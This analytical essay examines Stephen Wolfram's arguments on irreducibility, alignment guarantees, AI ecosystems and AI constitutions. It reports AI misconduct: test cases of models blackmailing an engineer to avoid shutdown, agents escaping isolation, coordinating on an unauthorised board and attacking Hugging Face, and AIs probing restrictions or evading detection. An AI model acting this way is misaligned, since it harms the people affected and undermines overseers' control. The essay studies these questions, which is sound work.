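Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, think developers can produce useful guarantees about effects in the world. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model. The proof can show that the probability of harm is below a limit, rather than that harm is impossible. They note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and want developers of sufficiently powerful or risky AI to bear the burden of showing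 that it is safe.

The hardest part of such a proof is modeling the world. A proof that the pump delivers no more than 100 units holds only if the motor follows the program. A similar proof for an AI that gives medical advice would need a model of its patients, their doctors and whatever they might do with the advice. If the world is irreducible, as Wolfram thinks, any workable model has to leave things out, and the proof does not cover them.

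However, a model can be useful without predicting much. An engineer who designs a bridge for the heaviest possible traffic does not need to know which lorries will cross it. Similarly, a verifier could assume the worst about everything it cannot predict and approve only actions that would be safe even then. This could work for a pump or a power grid, where the controller can take only a limited number of actions. For an agent with unrestricted access to the internet, the worst case is so bad that the verifier would have to reject nearly every useful action.

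### Predicting the win without the moves

Another objection is that we can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone playing a strong chess engine can be very confident that it will win, but cannot predict its moves. Anyone who could would play as well as the engine. Perhaps we could be equally confident that a well-designed AI will help its users, whatever steps it takes.

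Wolfram's framework allows for predictions like "the engine wins," which would be a pocket of reducibility. That prediction also has a lot of evidence behind it, because the engine has played many games by the same rules and everyone agrees on who won. Outside games, an AI encounters new situations, and people often disagree on whether it did well.

Even in games, a strong record doesn't guarantee that a program will keep winning. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, although the program was far stronger than any human in ordinary play. He exploited a weakness that another program had found.

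The chess comparison can also support the opposite conclusion about safety. We expect the engine to win because it is good at reaching its goal, and we could expect a very capable AI with a harmful goal to succeed for the same reason. Predicting that an AI will reach its goal is therefore reassuring only if we know what the goal is.

### Low risk instead of certainty

Engineers rarely prove that something will never fail. For large airliners, regulators generally require that a catastrophic failure of a system be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. In many industries, developers write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Even if Wolfram is right that nobody can guarantee alignment, evidence that an AI is safe enough for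 a stated use could still give people good reason to use it.

The best reply on Wolfram's behalf is that irreducibility also makes low risk hard to establish. In his essay on bugs, Wolfram examines small Turing machines that appear to add 1 to any number. One is correct for every number from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20. Another, slightly larger, is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. He expects some programs to have bugs so rare that no practical number of tests would find them.

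How much a test reveals depends on how people choose the cases. The machine that fails at 15 also fails at every sixteenth number after it. Someone who tries only numbers below 15 will miss the fault, while 50 random tests over a large range would expose it about 96% of the time. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one case in 1,000 fails, provided the cases in use resemble the tests. But an attacker will look for cases that fail, as Pelrine did, and a new task may contain them by accident.

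For AI, much therefore depends on how reliably good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic research on this question. In fictional tests, some earlier Claude models had misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

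They then tried examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on cases that closely resemble a test can make the results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues write that even Opus 4.5's score of zero on these tests is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

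Other experiments have also had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values if they had earlier trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. This supports Wolfram's claim that examples alone do not determine how an AI will extrapolate, but it also gives developers a way to influence the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, but researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes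 poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Researchers can make AI behave better, but they still find out how widely an improvement applies mostly by testing it. Wolfram would expect this. He compares trained neural networks to trained wild animals, which he thinks nobody can be sure about. But researchers would see the same results if the networks had undiscovered regularities, so these results are weak evidence that the networks are irreducible.

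Research into the internals of neural networks has not settled the question either. In 2023 Wolfram predicted that looking inside an irreducible AI would not reveal a simple explanation of why it did something. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now focuses more on detecting particular kinds of misbehaviour and finding their causes. In Wolfram's terms, it is looking for pockets of reducibility. But Lindsey attributes the change to the immediate needs of safety work, and does not say that a full understanding is impossible.

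## What Wolfram concludes about AI risk and governance

If nobody can guarantee how a powerful AI will behave, people need other ways to live with it. Wolfram argued in his 2023 essay on jobs and human history that people have long practice at this, because they have always depended on nature, which they can only partly predict.

### Adapting to AIs as people adapt to nature

Wolfram mainly compares a world run largely by AIs to the weather, which people can partly predict but must also prepare to be surprised by. The surprises from AIs might include "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age". People would understand AIs through something closer to psychology than to exact science, and would have to build a civilisation that such surprises could not seriously damage. For instance, a hospital that lets AIs schedule its operations could keep enough staff who know how to run the wards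 without them.

Wolfram admits that people are less prepared for AIs than for nature. Humans and their ancestors evolved in nature for billions of years, and their senses and habits take advantage of its pockets of reducibility. People have not yet found such pockets in AIs. He suspects that a new science of AIs will help less than choosing carefully how to live around them.

The comparison with storms fails if an AI works against the people who are trying to adapt to it. An AI pursuing a goal may search for the weakest point in its restrictions, which a storm does not do with a sea wall. People can also decide how many AIs to run, what to connect them to and when to shut them down, choices they do not have with storms, even if they cannot foresee everything the AIs will do.

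### An ecosystem with no lone winner

Wolfram thinks irreducibility rules out an "apex intelligence", the commonly feared AI that improves itself until it dominates everything else, because no computational system can be best at everything. For any achievement, he argues, some other program will do better. His example is how long a Turing machine runs before it stops. For any limit, such as a billion steps, some machine runs longer and still stops, for example by counting to a billion and one.

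He also appeals to metabiology, a field founded by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which models evolution as random changes to computer programs. In Chaitin's model, a program's fitness is the size of the number it computes. There is no largest number, so evolution never runs out of improvements. Wolfram concludes that an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner is inevitable.

But endless improvement does not imply an ecosystem. Chaitin's model has one program at a time, and each fitter program replaces the last. AIs could follow the same pattern, with one dominant system after another. The Turing machine example also depends on machines of unlimited size. Among machines with a fixed number of states, one runs longest before stopping. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that the maximum for five states and two symbols, starting from a blank tape, is 47,176,870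 steps. Real AIs run on a limited number of chips, so one could be the best those chips allow at a given task.

An AI also doesn't need to be best at everything to overpower people. Humans are slower than cheetahs and weaker than gorillas, yet the survival of both species now depends largely on human decisions. An AI that was unusually good at breaking into computers might disable its rivals before anyone built a better one, even though a better program would still be mathematically possible.

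Wolfram thinks nature is in enough of an equilibrium that nothing too dramatic is likely to happen to us, apart from accidents such as asteroids. If AIs form an ecosystem, he expects them to reach an equilibrium eventually too. But nature's record is not reassuring, since biologists estimate that more than 99% of species that ever lived are extinct, and most disappeared outside the great mass extinctions. Competition among the powerful does not necessarily protect the weak either. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand around 1300 lived in many groups, none of which ruled the others, yet within about two centuries they had hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction.

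Irreducibility also makes Wolfram's optimism harder to defend, because if nobody can foresee what AIs will do, he can't predict that they will settle into an equilibrium that suits people.

Wolfram accepts part of this. He writes that AIs are new and may behave differently from nature, and that the ecosystem may not arrive in the short term. He thinks that until it does, concentrating AI in a few systems could make its behaviour less stable. He adds that AIs trained on human examples may inherit a "drive to win", perhaps against people. These are large concessions, because people have to survive the short term to benefit from any later equilibrium.

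### Whether many AIs are easier to manage than one

Wolfram discussed more immediate dangers in August 2023 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). According to the notes for MLST's *STEPHEN WOLFRAM 2.0* (2023), he said that things can go wrong through uncontrolled actuation, which means letting an AI's output cause actions in the world unchecked. For example, a bad trading plan loses money only once somebody connects the AI that wrote it to an account. He also discussed how to build networks of trust between AIs and suggested that many AIs may be easier to manage than one.

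In another interview, excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he gave the example of ChatGPT writing code in his company's language, which he could then run on his own computer. Limits on actuation, like the cap on the pump's settings, work even if nobody can predict the output. But people now use AI agents because they can act, so strict limits remove much of their value.

In *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Mangu-Ward asked Wolfram in April 2024 whether competition among AIs might restrain them. He replied that a society of AIs is more stable than a single ruling AI, and that "at a superficial level" it prevents some kinds of crazy behaviour.

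There is good reason to think that several AIs checking a plan are more likely to catch a serious flaw than one, but this depends on the AIs failing independently. Suppose ten AIs check a plan and each misses a serious flaw 10% of the time. All ten will miss it in about one in ten billion cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but in one in ten cases if they share the same blind spot.

AIs trained on similar data by similar methods may well share blind spots. Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both said in July that their AI models had acted on their own. Anthropic disclosed hacking by three of its models, which suggests that a second model from the same company may not be a reliable check on the first.

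Copies of a single model are even more likely to fail together. Veiga reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. A swarm of identical agents could act in as many places as a group of different AIs, but it would lack the variety that Wolfram hopes will keep AIs in balance.

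In 2023, Wolfram considered whether everyone could have a personal AI with its own principles, but he saw that this would not be enough where people share an environment and have to make decisions together. He thought more computing power could remove the need for some shared decisions. For example, if every car could calculate a path around all the others, people would not have to agree on which side of the road to drive on.

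These studies used particular tasks and simulations, so they cannot show whether AIs with different makers and principles would reach a stable balance over decades. They are evidence against the simpler claim that having more AIs makes them easier to manage. An incident in July 2026 is also evidence against it. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

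### Choosing the goals

Wolfram thinks people will keep the task of deciding what is worth doing, however capable AIs become. Irreducibility implies there will always be more to invent and discover than any AI can explore, so somebody has to choose a direction, and he holds that no theory can determine the right one. An AI might work out how to make a city quieter or denser, but it cannot calculate which the residents ought to want. In his view, an AI's goals have to come from outside it, whereas human goals come from biology and culture.

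This argument shows that there will be choices to make, but leaves open whether people will make them. Wolfram writes that "something—or someone" will have to choose. He told Mangu-Ward that AIs will suggest what to do much as a GPS suggests a route, and that many people will just follow. Anyone who accepts every suggestion is in practice letting the AI choose. An AI can also get a goal from outside itself that nobody chose, such as a drive to win absorbed from human examples. Wolfram expects that AIs will one day form a civilisation with its own history, whose behaviour people may no longer be able to describe in terms of goals they recognise.

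### The AI constitution

Wolfram wants people to write down their goals and limits for AIs in an AI constitution, a set of principles that AIs are meant to follow. Wolfram (2016), in *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, connected the idea to Gottfried Leibniz's hope, three centuries earlier, of turning law into computation. Wolfram (2018), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, said that even "be nice to humans" is complicated to define, and called Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics a very simple version of what AIs need.

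Wolfram would write most of the constitution in a precise computational language, because ordinary language becomes unwieldy when people try to make it exact. He considers his company's Wolfram Language the only true computational language, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal.

Wolfram concedes that some terms would remain fuzzy and that neural networks would have to work out their meaning from examples, which gives up much of the precision. For example, a rule forbidding any action with an estimated harm above 5 is exact, but if a trained network estimates the harm, the rule is only as reliable as the network.

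Wolfram does not think there is one correct constitution. AIs that imitated what people do would copy their faults, and people disagree about what they aspire to. One policy might be very good for 99% of people and very bad for 1%, while another is fairly good for 60% and fairly bad for 40%, and no theorem determines which to prefer. He expects different groups to adopt different constitutions. In 2024 he described a thought experiment called "promptocracy", in which everyone writes a short essay about how the world should be and an AI consults all the essays whenever the government makes a decision. The AI would still need a principle for weighing one essay against another, and Wolfram wrote in 2023 that AI offers no fundamentally new solution to this problem.

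He also argues from Gödel's theorem that any list of ethical principles will leave some new situations unsettled. His argument treats the principles as axioms. Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer can list them, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. This remains true when more axioms are added, as long as the set stays consistent and a computer can still list it.

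The analogy to Gödel's theorem is loose, because a set of rules can settle every case if it includes a default. In criminal courts, for example, the defendant is acquitted if the evidence leaves reasonable doubt. Similarly, an AI could have a rule to ask a person whenever it has not reached a decision within a minute. A default always produces an answer, although it may be a bad one in an emergency. The main difficulty is writing rules that give good answers in situations nobody has imagined, and this difficulty does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

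Human law copes with unforeseen cases by changing, as legislators pass new laws and judges set precedents. Wolfram worries that a world run automatically by AIs under a fixed constitution would have no room for such changes. People might see a bad outcome as a bug, but an AI following its constitution would have no way to recognise it as one. He doubts that a self-revising constitution would solve the problem, since nobody could predict whether the revisions would be right.

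This is a strong argument against making a constitution permanent and then leaving AIs to run everything. It is much weaker against constitutions that people can amend, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic calls it "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior" (quoted in an essay in Naked Punch). Anthropic published a first version in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. The newer version is in ordinary English, and it mostly explains reasons and asks for good judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions.

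Anthropic uses this document to train Claude, which does not run it as a program, so nearly all of it depends on the extrapolation from text and examples that Wolfram wanted to confine to the fuzzy terms. But Anthropic can change the text and retrain the model when something goes wrong. This doesn't require people to foresee every failure, but they do need to notice failures in time and be able to undo the damage. An amendment would come too late for a catastrophe, and it would not reach copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

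### Later views on extinction and regulation

Wolfram accepted in 2023 that AIs could wipe people out, as nature could, but did not estimate the probability. When Mangu-Ward asked whether people were too panicked about AI or not enough, he said it depended on which people, since some expected AIs to "eat us all" and others thought AIs were stupid. Wolfram's publishing company listed the 2023 essay as an ebook for summer 2026, with the same section headings, including "So Will It End Badly?"

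In a livestream transcribed as *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM June 12 2026 Transcript* (2026), a viewer asked Wolfram about the danger depicted in the film *WALL-E*, where machines do everything and people do nothing. He called this a serious possibility but thought that most people dislike being idle for long.

Wolfram has emphasised the drawbacks of strict control in AI regulation, repeating in 2024 that an AI restricted to predictable behaviour "can't do very much". He also called for new political philosophy, comparable to the work on democracy about 400 years ago, to deal with AIs that have responsibilities in the world.

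In a January 2026 livestream, transcribed as *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026), Wolfram rejected a general legal requirement to label AI-generated pictures and videos because he saw no clear point at which software edits, such as removing red eyes, turn a photograph into an AI-generated picture. He would accept a narrower rule, modelled on trademark law, that required a label when viewers might mistake an artificial likeness for a real person. He also said that AI will not be outlawed and that people who use it to write scientific papers must remain responsible for them.

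The lack of a clear boundary is a weaker objection than Wolfram suggests. Governments set speed limits even though there is no natural boundary between safe and dangerous driving speeds. The advantage of his narrower rule is that it targets the deception itself, whichever tool produced the picture.

By June 2026 Wolfram was considering how to hold an AI responsible. Companies can own property and be sued, but a person is always behind them. An AI could earn cryptocurrency online and pay its own costs without an owner. Threats of punishment might not deter it, because an AI does not seem to care what happens to it. Wolfram therefore suggested an "AI prison", which would cut a harmful AI off from society regardless of how it felt. He thought this might also lead AIs to behave better, but he was not sure.

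Isolation could stop a particular system from doing more harm. But as Wolfram noted in the same answer, people can copy AIs, so isolating one copy wouldn't stop the others. The effect on other AIs would depend on how well people detect bad behaviour. If developers replaced each AI they caught with a better-behaved one, AIs' behaviour could improve even if they didn't fear punishment, but with poor detection the same process would favour AIs that misbehave without getting caught.
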